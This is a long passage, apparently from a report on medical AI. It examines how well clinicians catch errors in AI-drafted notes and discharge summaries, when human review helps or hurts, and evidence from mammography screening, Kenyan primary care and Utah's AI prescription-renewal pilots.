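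Most of the checking therefore has to happen before the dangerous step. The surgeon can touch a known bony landmark with the instrument tip to check that the screen shows the same place. This should be repeated if the patient's head or the tracking equipment moves, and before working near an artery or the base of the skull. If the position on the screen doesn't match the endoscope view, the surgeon should stop until someone finds out why. A match at one landmark doesn't guarantee accuracy a few centimetres deeper, and this check can't detect wrongly labelled anatomy or a path drawn through something the software failed to recognise.

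## Reviewing notes, summaries and messages written by AI

AI now drafts consultation notes, replies to patients' messages, and discharge summaries, which tell patients and their GPs what happened in hospital. A clinician is meant to correct each draft before anyone relies on it. Unlike a surgeon, who can compare a navigation screen with the patient on the table, a doctor reviewing an AI-written note often has only a memory of the consultation to check it against, and the patient may already have gone home.

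### How speech and records become a draft

An ambient scribe produces a note in two steps. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript and labels who said what. An LLM then selects what seems clinically relevant and arranges it as a note, sometimes also using parts of the existing record. The second step requires judgement about what a record can safely leave out, as O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *For the record*, a review of 57 studies.

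The first step, transcription, is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Professional human transcribers have a rate of about 6%. In a test of ten systems on narrated orthodontic records, the best commercial one reached 5.4%, but clinically significant errors still occurred across the tools. One system transcribed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day as an instruction to wear it for at least ten minutes.

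Such mistakes barely change the word error rate because it counts every word equally. If a doctor and patient exchange 1,500 words and the software drops the "not" from "do not take this with ibuprofen", the error rate rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. Software also often mishears or omits "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's whole answer to a question about chest pain. Error rates are higher in noisy rooms, when several people speak, and for non-native English speakers. O'Kane and colleagues also cite a study in which error rates were higher for Black patients than for white patients.

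An LLM drafts a discharge summary from what staff wrote during the stay. It has to interpret their shorthand and select the entries that still matter, but there is no speech to mishear. The table shows five ways a draft can go wrong. The examples of a wrong person, an invention and an omission come from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), which describes a trial of an ambient scribe at UC Davis Health in California. The example of a wrong expansion comes from the Kenyan clinics.

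| Error | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | Speech recognition produces the wrong words | "Ten minutes" instead of "16 hours" |
| Wrong person | The software attributes a statement or fact to someone else | A spouse's anxiety medicine listed as the patient's |
| Invention | The LLM adds something with no basis in the source | A history of osteoporosis |
| Omission | The LLM leaves out something that matters | The patient's weight loss and fatigue |
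| Wrong expansion | The LLM spells out an abbreviation incorrectly | "Fair general condition" (FGC) as "female genital circumcision" |

### Error rates per note and per sentence

At UC Davis, 31 physicians volunteered to use an AI scribe in July and August 2024. It drafted 7,545 notes, and the physicians rated 356 of them (4.7%), typically about four hours after the visit. They found omissions in 64 of the 356 notes (18%) and hallucinations in 41 (11.5%). In 33 notes (9.3%), the scribe had misattributed something from the visit or included it by mistake. About two thirds of the rated notes raised no concerns.

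In 19 notes (5.3%), the physicians found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan. At the same rate, about 400 of the 7,545 notes would have contained one. That projection is rough, because the physicians were volunteers and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. They also relied on their own knowledge of the visit, so they would have missed an omission if they had forgotten the same fact.

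Asgari and colleagues classified 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes as hallucinated, or about 191 sentences. They also found an omission rate of 3.45%, but O'Kane and colleagues give this as a share of the sentences in the transcript, not in the note, so the two percentages can't be added together. An error counted as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

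The table applies these rates to a note of 40 sentences, drafted from a conversation that is assumed to have 100.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Expected number | 40 × 0.0147 = 0.59 | 100 × 0.0345 = 3.45 |
| Share that are major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Expected number of major errors | 0.26 | 0.58 |

A clinician who signs ten such notes a day should therefore expect about six hallucinated sentences, two or three of them major. This assumes the clinician's AI scribe makes errors at the same rate as the systems in the study, and that the rate doesn't change with note length.

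If each sentence in a 40-sentence note had the same independent 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, about 45% of notes would contain at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853⁴⁰). Hallucinations probably cluster in confusing consultations, so fewer notes would contain any, but some would contain several.

A hallucination is more likely to be a major error than an omission is. But omissions are so much more common that they would cause more major errors than hallucinations would in any conversation longer than about 45 sentences. In this example, a reviewer who looks only for false statements would miss most of the major errors.

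The UC Davis physicians found hallucinations in 11.5% of notes, far below 45%. If their notes also averaged 40 sentences and the errors were independent, that would be about 0.3% of sentences, a fifth of the rate Asgari and colleagues found. The products differed, and checking each sentence probably reveals more errors than a quick rating by a busy physician. Neither rate is a safe estimate for another scribe. O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison in which only 35.8% of statements were consistent when different scribes documented the same consultation.

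### What reviewers correct and what they miss

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), an October preprint, describes a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department that compared AI drafts with the records clinicians finally signed. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an LLM running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

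Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. Their detection rate depended heavily on the type of error.

| Error in the AI draft | Total | Corrected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% |

These are small numbers from one hospital, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference unless most of the errors came from a few drafts.

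When an LLM expands an abbreviation wrongly, the error may be harder to notice than an unsupported addition because it replaces something that was in the notes. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. If the LLM picks the wrong one, the sentence still looks normal, and a reviewer who reads only the draft never sees the abbreviation that would have raised the question. A doctor who has just treated the child can more easily catch an unsupported addition, because they know it didn't happen.

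Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. But with only 58 AI-drafted records, the true rate of serious discrepancies in such records could still be as high as about 5%. The trial found no difference in how well families understood the discharge information, and it did not measure the children's later health.

Other clinicians may notice a mistake in a note before it matters, but a reply to a patient goes straight to someone who may act on it. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. They probably missed a larger share of the errors, since a doctor can edit a draft without correcting the mistake in it. The physicians may have read less carefully than they would at work because no real patients were involved, but they also had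 no patients waiting to be seen, which may have given them more time to read.

Review can still remove most serious mistakes. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) describes a small randomised trial of editing LLM drafts at Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen physicians wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated eye patients. Eight edited LLM drafts, and nine wrote the documents themselves from a template. Eye specialists then rated every document from 0 to 10 without knowing which group it came from. They also rated the unedited LLM drafts.

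| Average rating | Discharge summary | Referral letter |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited LLM draft | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Written by a physician | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| LLM draft edited by a physician | 7.8 | 8.0 |

Editing turned the lowest-rated documents into the highest-rated ones, but in the main analysis their advantage over physician-written documents was statistically significant only for referral letters. It is unclear from the overall ratings how much of the improvement came from correcting facts rather than improving the wording. Only one specialist rated each case, so it is also unknown whether another would have agreed.

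Editing can also remove useful information. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports a study in a South Korean emergency department in which reviewers scored discharge notes from 1 to 5. For completeness, unedited LLM drafts scored 4.34, drafts edited by physicians scored 4.23, and notes written without AI scored 4.03. Physicians may have good reasons to shorten a draft, but they can introduce an error if they delete a line about a pending test.

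### Studies of AI discharge summaries

Several hospitals have reported good results with AI discharge summaries. Imperial College London describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays, in which researchers used summaries generated by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI LLM, for half the stays and clinicians' original summaries for the other half. Twelve doctors who routinely write such summaries assessed them without knowing which ones AI had written. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. They also rated the AI summaries as more accurate and complete, and less likely to contain potentially harmful mistakes or gaps.

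AI drafts should not be compared with a perfect record, because clinicians often write discharge summaries in a hurry and leave things out. But the study measured whether doctors would approve a summary, not what share of the AI's errors they could find, and some of the AI summaries contained incorrect information.

TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 hospital physicians at Stanford Health Care used AI summaries in their everyday work. Each night, the system drafted a summary from the patient's notes, cross-checked it and added citations. Physicians used the AI text in 57% of the pilot's 384 discharges.

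The physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries and rated 88% of the unedited drafts as having no potential for harm. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. One draft seemed likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided it posed no risk. Stanford (2026) describes the summaries as safe and associates the tool with lower burnout scores.

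The researchers were not very worried about the omissions, because physicians could identify them during review and the omissions did not change immediate decisions. However, the 25% includes only omissions that a physician identified. Physicians' impressions of the tool were also not always accurate. Nearly a third thought it saved them more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant.

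Researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York compared clinicians' summaries of 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023 with summaries drafted by an LLM. Ten resident physicians edited both kinds, and senior physicians then judged the results. Neither group knew which summaries came from AI. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, report that residents changed 32% of the characters in the AI summaries and 45% in the clinicians'. Overall quality did not differ significantly. The AI summaries were more complete but contained more hallucinations, some of which remained after editing.

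The residents had ten minutes to read the record of a patient they had never met and three minutes to edit. Subramanian and Rosner suggest that this may have limited their ability to find subtle errors. A doctor who had treated the patient would know more but might not have more time.

William Small, who led the study, worries that AI text can convince clinicians that it is correct. In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, he says that busy people easily copy and paste without thinking about the later effects of an error. NYU Langone has since linked each fact in a draft to the note it came from. Trust in the software probably does not fully explain the errors that remained, because the residents did not know which accounts were AI-written, although some may have guessed. Fluent writing alone may make people read less critically, whether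 a person or AI wrote it.

HealthDay's *ACP* (2026) describes a study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers worked from recordings of the same five primary care cases. The human notes had higher average scores in all five. The gap was largest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. The products, documents and human writers all differed from Imperial's, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a hospital can't assume that Imperial's 92% will apply to the scribe it has bought.

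### Why approval is not proof of accuracy

A signature shows that a clinician accepted the text, but not that they compared it with what the patient said or with the original records. A doctor may be right to approve a draft because it is clear and plausible, but this check will miss errors that look plausible.

O'Kane and colleagues found that note-quality scores did not consistently match clinical safety, and that AI notes generally scored better for organisation and readability than for accuracy. According to UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases*, reviewers at Stony Brook University preferred the AI summary for 95% of 60 long hospital stays, but they found errors in both the AI and the human summaries.

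Edit counts are also an unreliable measure of how well clinicians review drafts. At UC Davis, physicians left 143 (14.9%) of the 960 notes with edit data unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Those who changed little may have hardly read their drafts, but they may also have seen simpler cases or cared less about style. The unedited notes may all have been correct, since the physicians had no concerns about 68% of the notes they rated. In the paediatric trial, by contrast, clinicians edited most of the drafts and still left 16 of 22 wrong expansions in place.

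HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) reports that Abridge, a US ambient scribe company, says it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments. These can reveal a sudden drop in quality, but they mainly reflect problems that clinicians noticed. Measuring the problems they missed requires an audit that compares the draft and the final record with the source.

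Even a transcript is incomplete. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California, told HealthDay that Abridge's scribe was poor at picking up emotional tone. With a manic patient, he said, the way something is said can matter more than the words. His note could match the transcript line by line and still lack the most important observation of the session, which only someone who was in the room could add.

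Careful checking also takes time. In one simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would add up to 90 minutes for a clinic of 20 patients. HealthDay cites a study of five hospitals in which the heaviest users of AI scribes saved just over half an hour a day. With 20 patients, two extra minutes of checking per note would use up that saving. Managers who expect a scribe to make room for more appointments will therefore probably leave clinicians less time to find its errors.

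A reviewer with only a minute or two should concentrate on the details that would change the patient's care. As with treatment advice, they can list the diagnosis, medication changes and follow-up plan they expect before opening the draft. They should reread doses, dates and the word "not" slowly. If the draft spells out an abbreviation, they should check it against the original. None of the studies above tested this routine, so nobody knows how many errors it would catch.

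### The London diabetes record

A reviewer can also find an error but fail to correct it. In the summer of 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening appointment, although he had never been diagnosed with diabetes.

The invitation resulted from an entry in his GP record, written by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Annie's summary did not mention this and stated instead that he had come in with chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from angina due to coronary artery disease, and that he had been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes late the previous year. It also listed medicines with doses, and named a hospital that does not exist, "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

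According to an NHS representative, a medical summariser at the practice, who prepares summaries for patients' records, reviewed the draft and noticed problems. The summariser was then distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version rather than the updated version". The false diagnosis entered the record and led to the screening invitation.

The man assumed the letter was an administrative mistake, although he briefly worried that he might have an undiagnosed condition. The next day, at a routine blood test booked before the letter arrived, the nurse looked at his record and questioned the entry. They went through the notes together and found the AI-generated summary.

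The NHS representative called the episode "a one-off case of human error". That describes the last step accurately, but the summariser did not invent the diabetes. The case also shows a limit of the experiments described above, most of which measure whether reviewers notice or change an error. The summariser apparently did both, but the patient's record was still wrong. Reopening the saved entry and rereading the diagnosis and medicines would probably have revealed the mistake within seconds.

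A single case can't show how often this happens, and an unnecessary invitation to an eye test is a minor harm. The list of medicines could have been more dangerous if the man had arrived at an emergency department unable to speak. He was lucky that the false diagnosis triggered a letter to him and he saw a nurse a day later. An invented condition that triggers no letter might stay in a record for years.

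## Deciding how much of the work a person should do

The summariser in London spotted problems in the AI draft, but the false diagnosis still entered the patient's record. A human check takes staff time whether or not it works, and a reviewer can reject a correct output. Before adding a check, a hospital should estimate whether patients would do better with it, without it, or with the work divided differently.

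### Comparing AI alone with AI plus review

Three numbers are enough for a first estimate. Let e be the AI's error rate, m the share of its errors that the reviewer misses (100% minus the detection rate), and o the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Then:

final error rate = em + (1 − e)o

The first term covers AI errors that remain after review, and the second covers errors the reviewer introduces. The table uses illustrative numbers for 10,000 cases, with e at 5% and m at 65%.

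| | AI alone | With review, o = 1% | With review, o = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that remain | 500 | 325 | 325 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 0 | 95 | 190 |
| Final errors | 500 (5%) | 420 (4.2%) | 515 (5.15%) |

The reviewer corrects 175 AI errors in each review column. Review reduces the total number of errors if the reviewer overrides 1% of correct outputs, but increases it at 2%. The break-even override rate is o = e(1 − m)/(1 − e), where e is the AI's error rate and m is the share of its errors the reviewer misses. Here it is about 1.8%. The formula treats every output as either right or wrong, so a reviewer who replaces one wrong dose with another counts as having missed the error.

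Real reviewers can be well past the break-even point. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, e was 12.5%, m was 66.3% and o was 10.4%. The formula gives a final error rate of 17.4%, compared with 12.5% for the software alone.

Review becomes harder to justify as AI improves. If the AI's error rate (e) falls to 1% and the reviewer still misses 65% of its errors (m), the reviewer can wrongly override only about 0.35% of correct outputs (o) before review does more harm than good. If complacency then raises m to 80%, the limit falls to about 0.2%. But a reviewer who trusts the software more will probably override it less often, so o may fall as m rises. A hospital therefore has to measure both rates, and do so again when it changes the software.

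### Severity, reversibility and the alternative

Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. With an override rate of 2%, the reviewer in the table corrects 175 errors and introduces 190. If each corrected error would have done twice as much harm as each introduced one, the review is still worthwhile, because it prevents 350 units of harm and causes 190. Conversely, a reviewer who fixes trivial wording but sometimes cancels an urgent referral could reduce the number of errors and still leave patients worse off.

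If staff can undo a mistake before it does harm, they can check the output after the software has acted, so the patient doesn't have to wait. They have to check it beforehand when a mistake can't be undone, such as a cut in an artery.

The comparison should also include the clinician's own error rate. Suppose clinicians working alone make the wrong decision in 10% of cases. All three columns in the table would then be better than ordinary care, and a hospital that rejected the software because it is wrong 5% of the time would be choosing the worst option. Where no clinician is available, the alternative to the software may be no care. In Wu and colleagues' study of specialist questions, doing nothing risked severe harm more often than following any of the AI systems.

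Checking also takes time. At one minute each, 10,000 checks take about 167 hours. With an override rate of 1%, they prevent a net 80 errors, or roughly one for every two hours of a clinician's work. That is a good use of time if the errors would be fatal, but not if they would cause only minor harm, such as dry skin.

### Who gives the first opinion

Most hospitals will keep a clinician involved in diagnosis and will have to decide whether the AI or the clinician goes first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on the disagreements.

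Twenty-seven physicians could see the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources such as medical reference sites, then saw the AI's analysis and kept or revised their answers. Their first answers were the no-AI baseline.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
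| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for AI alone, which appears to be the rounded median. Both orders were significantly better than the physicians' unaided answers, and neither differed significantly from AI alone. The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points.

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher than those who saw it second on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers most likely to affect a patient. Anchoring could explain this, since the AI's answers were better on average than the physicians' own. But the result doesn't show that seeing the AI first is safer when the AI is wrong. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial cannot give a value for m. Even so, in the group that saw the AI second, scores on these answers fell in 12 cases, though they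 rose in 52.

The physicians also influenced the AI. In the group that answered first, each physician pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the instructions told the model to ignore them while producing its own answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them and 3% when it had not. The AI's agreement may therefore reflect the physician's own answer rather than an independent assessment. A simple precaution is to give the model only the case until it has produced its answer, then add the physician's answer for comparison.

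The trial grew out of earlier work by Ethan Goh and colleagues. In their 2024 trial, physicians with ordinary access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than both groups. In a later trial on patient management, physicians scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer (summarised in Bokov, Panin and colleagues, *AI Consilium*, 2026).

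### Letting AI decide how many people look

In breast screening, two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram, although most of the women have no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could direct some of that effort to the scans that needed it most. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,934 women. Researchers randomly assigned the women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI sorted the scans into those to be read by one radiologist and those to be read by two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

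The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round (or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening). This rate is a better test of safety than the number of cancers found, because a more sensitive system may find extra cancers that would never have caused trouble. A rise in the rate would suggest that one reader was missing cancers that two would have caught.

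| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit of the interval was below that, so the result met their standard for being no worse. It doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers, because the interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), but this comparison was only descriptive.

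ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI reduced screen-reading workload by 44% in earlier results from the MASAI trial. If each scan would otherwise have two readings, that leaves an average of about 1.1. The saving came entirely from second readings, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. MASAI is therefore strong evidence that AI can replace many second readers in a programme like Sweden's, but it didn't test screening without a radiologist.

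### Having AI check the clinician

Penda Health's clinical officers in Nairobi make the decisions and an LLM called AI Consult checks them for mistakes, which reverses the usual roles. The formula still applies, but e is now the clinician's error rate, m is the share of the clinician's errors that remain after the AI's warnings, and o is the share of correct decisions that the clinician changes because of bad warnings.

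The first version of Penda's tool gave advice only when the clinician asked for it, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means the tool found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning marks a safety-critical problem, and the clinician must acknowledge the warning before continuing.

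Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which an AI tool helped by prompting a clinical officer named Njeri to check an infant's heart. Her stethoscope picked up a whoosh that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Njeri said the child would otherwise have gone home.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians who had the second version of AI Consult with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians rated the visit records without seeing patients' identities. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients,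 a difference that could be due to chance.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the warnings. The share of visits in the AI group that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. But the physicians rated clinicians' notes, and a tool that prompts for missing details will improve the notes even if the care stays the same. History-taking errors fell the most, by 32%. Penda and OpenAI employees carried out the study, which is another reason to give more weight to independent results.

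In the later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, treatment failed about equally often with and without the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) was also consistent with no effect. The researchers put the plausible range at between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

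The trial found better records when clinicians had the LLM tool. An expert panel that reviewed 2,000 visits was more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate in those cases. Consultations lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and running the tool cost about four US cents per patient. The tool made no clear difference to how often patients with a fever received the right antibiotic treatment. Clinicians did not follow 23% of the red warnings that the panel examined.

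These results suggest that an AI check can improve clinicians' decisions without measurably changing how patients feel two weeks later. Most people with a minor infection recover even after a poor prescription, so an AI check could prevent a treatment failure in only a few visits. Penda also had regular audits and feedback before the trial, so it may have had less room to improve than other clinics. A clinic with weaker supervision could gain more, but its staff might also follow more of the AI's bad advice.

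### Prescription renewals in Utah

The US state of Utah is testing how much physician review it can remove. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 eligible drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The state waived rules that would have prevented this use of AI, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

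A patient confirms their identity online and names the drug. The AI checks the earlier prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and looks for drug interactions and allergies. It then recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or refers the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change the treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and patients can always ask for a physician.

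The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review for AI prescription renewals. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI can handle that class by itself.

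The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the service had started, asked the state in April to suspend it. The board argued that a refill is a clinical decision. It is a chance to adjust a dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, and patients who skip this "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

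The state replied the next day that it would not suspend the pilot, because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. It also said that patients must see a physician at regular intervals, in person or remotely, and that it could change or cancel the programme. This was a good answer about the first phase, but it did not settle the board's objection to the third phase, in which most renewals would go out without the reassessment the board considers essential.

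The two sides also seem to have different ideas of an ordinary refill. The board compares the AI with a physician who reassesses the patient each time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considers whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record, compares the information the AI has with what clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. If physicians often approve refills after a glance at the drug's name, the AI's questions may be an improvement, but if physicians usually catch problems, patients will lose some protection when physicians are removed. An audit of ordinary refills would show which is more common.

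### Early results and what they can't show

Doctronic's first five months produced some figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. It passed the other 28% to a physician. According to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), physicians thought the caution was justified in 69% of those cases and excessive in 31%. Out of 1,000 requests, that would be:

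| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Refer to a physician | 193 | 87 | 280 |

Without the physician's approval, about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests would have gone to the pharmacy against a physician's judgement. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, so some of the 65 probably reflect ordinary differences of opinion rather than AI errors. Doctronic rated the disagreements reported in the early months as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

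However, agreement doesn't prove that the other 655 renewals were safe. The reviewers saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, and any error they missed counted as agreement. They were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities.

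A second renewal pilot has a clearer test for reducing review. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the company Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests, which physicians check before the prescription goes out. It then needs more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they check afterwards. Doctronic's 91% would fail that test if the two companies counted agreement the same way.

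Even a perfect score on 250 requests would be weak evidence that dangerous errors are rare enough. If the AI made one in every 1,000 renewals on average, the chance of seeing none would be 78% in the first 250 and 29% in all 1,250. A pilot of this size can detect a system that makes frequent errors, but it is too small to show that a system is safe enough for drugs that can kill.

The state has changed the pilot since it began. Its slides list better access to health records and the removal of one drug, but HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) says the state removed two drugs.

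### When no clinician sees the advice first

In October 2026 Utah also let an app from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to patients who have never had them. The patient scans their face and enters their medical history, and the AI scores the acne and chooses one of eight creams or gels. For the first 100 patients, a physician checks the prescriptions before the app sends them. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

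A monthly check of 10% of prescriptions barely protects the individual patient. A reviewer who found 35% of the errors in the prescriptions they read would find about 3.5% of all errors, usually after the patient had started the cream. The check is meant to show whether the system as a whole is getting worse. That may be enough for acne creams, whose main risks, according to Nolla's chief executive, are redness, dryness or peeling, but it would be reckless for blood thinners.

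John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects to AI practising medicine alone. He says such tools would have to meet very high standards, as humans do, and doubts that they can. Nolla's supporters can point out that the app costs about $5 a month, plus about $50 for medicines mixed to order, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Someone who can't afford the visit would probably get no prescription without the app.

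Other new pilots in Utah also start with full review and reduce it later. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one in which AI refills long-term medicines and another in which it plans pelvic floor exercises.

All of these services depend on the AI recognising when a patient needs a person. Legion's system must stop and call a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. When it fails to call one, only the patient is left to catch the error, and they may take the renewal as a sign that nothing is wrong.

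The same problem arises when software tells people directly how urgently they need care. Patients know how they feel better than any reviewer does, but most can't tell when a mild-sounding symptom is dangerous. One of the two possible errors is also much more serious than the other. Sending someone with indigestion to an emergency department wastes an afternoon, while telling someone with a heart attack to wait until Monday may kill them. The most important measure is therefore the software's sensitivity for true emergencies, which can be low even when overall accuracy is high. A developer can raise sensitivity by making the software more cautious, but if it sends everyone to hospital, patients will stop following its advice and emergency departments will fill up.

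### The case for review and the case against it

The best argument for review is that nobody knows e for the next patient. A trial measures e for selected cases and one version of the software, so it can miss a flaw that affects every patient of a certain kind. A clinician may also have information that the software lacks, as the nurse in Nevada did when he saw the dialysis catheter. The law may require human oversight in any case.

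The best argument against human review is that reviewers discard good advice. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, asked 250 physicians to write treatment strategies for difficult cases. An expert panel had already listed what a good strategy should cover. On a scale from 0 to 100, the physicians scored 53 alone, 61 with reference material and 66 with an AI system. For the same cases, the AI's own strategies scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it. The company behind the system took part in the study, and the scale rewards complete written plans, so some of the gap may come from details that physicians thought too obvious to write down. But physicians in the trial by Wu and colleagues also left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them.

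Review also delays care. A patient may run out of tablets while waiting for approval, and an urgent scan may go unread while a radiologist checks someone else's normal mammogram. These delays are easy to overlook because the patients affected never appear in an error report.

Neither argument settles the question for all of medicine. The first is stronger when the software is new, the patients are unusual or an error could be fatal. The second gets stronger with each good measurement of e on local patients. MASAI shows that a health service can act on the second argument gradually, by cutting second readings before it considers cutting first ones.

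### Matching the arrangement to the task

| Arrangement | Features of the task that favour it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician decides alone | Nobody has tested the AI on such patients, or the decisive information is not in the data | Fluids for a patient with an unrecorded dialysis catheter |
| The clinician decides and AI checks | Clinicians often make errors that the record can reveal, and they can dismiss a false warning quickly | Primary care at Penda |
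| The clinician answers first, then sees the AI's view | A wrong answer could do severe harm, and there is time for two opinions | A difficult diagnosis |
| AI answers first and the clinician decides | AI has proved more accurate on similar local patients, and the clinician can check its answer against the patient or another source | A common diagnosis with a confirming test |
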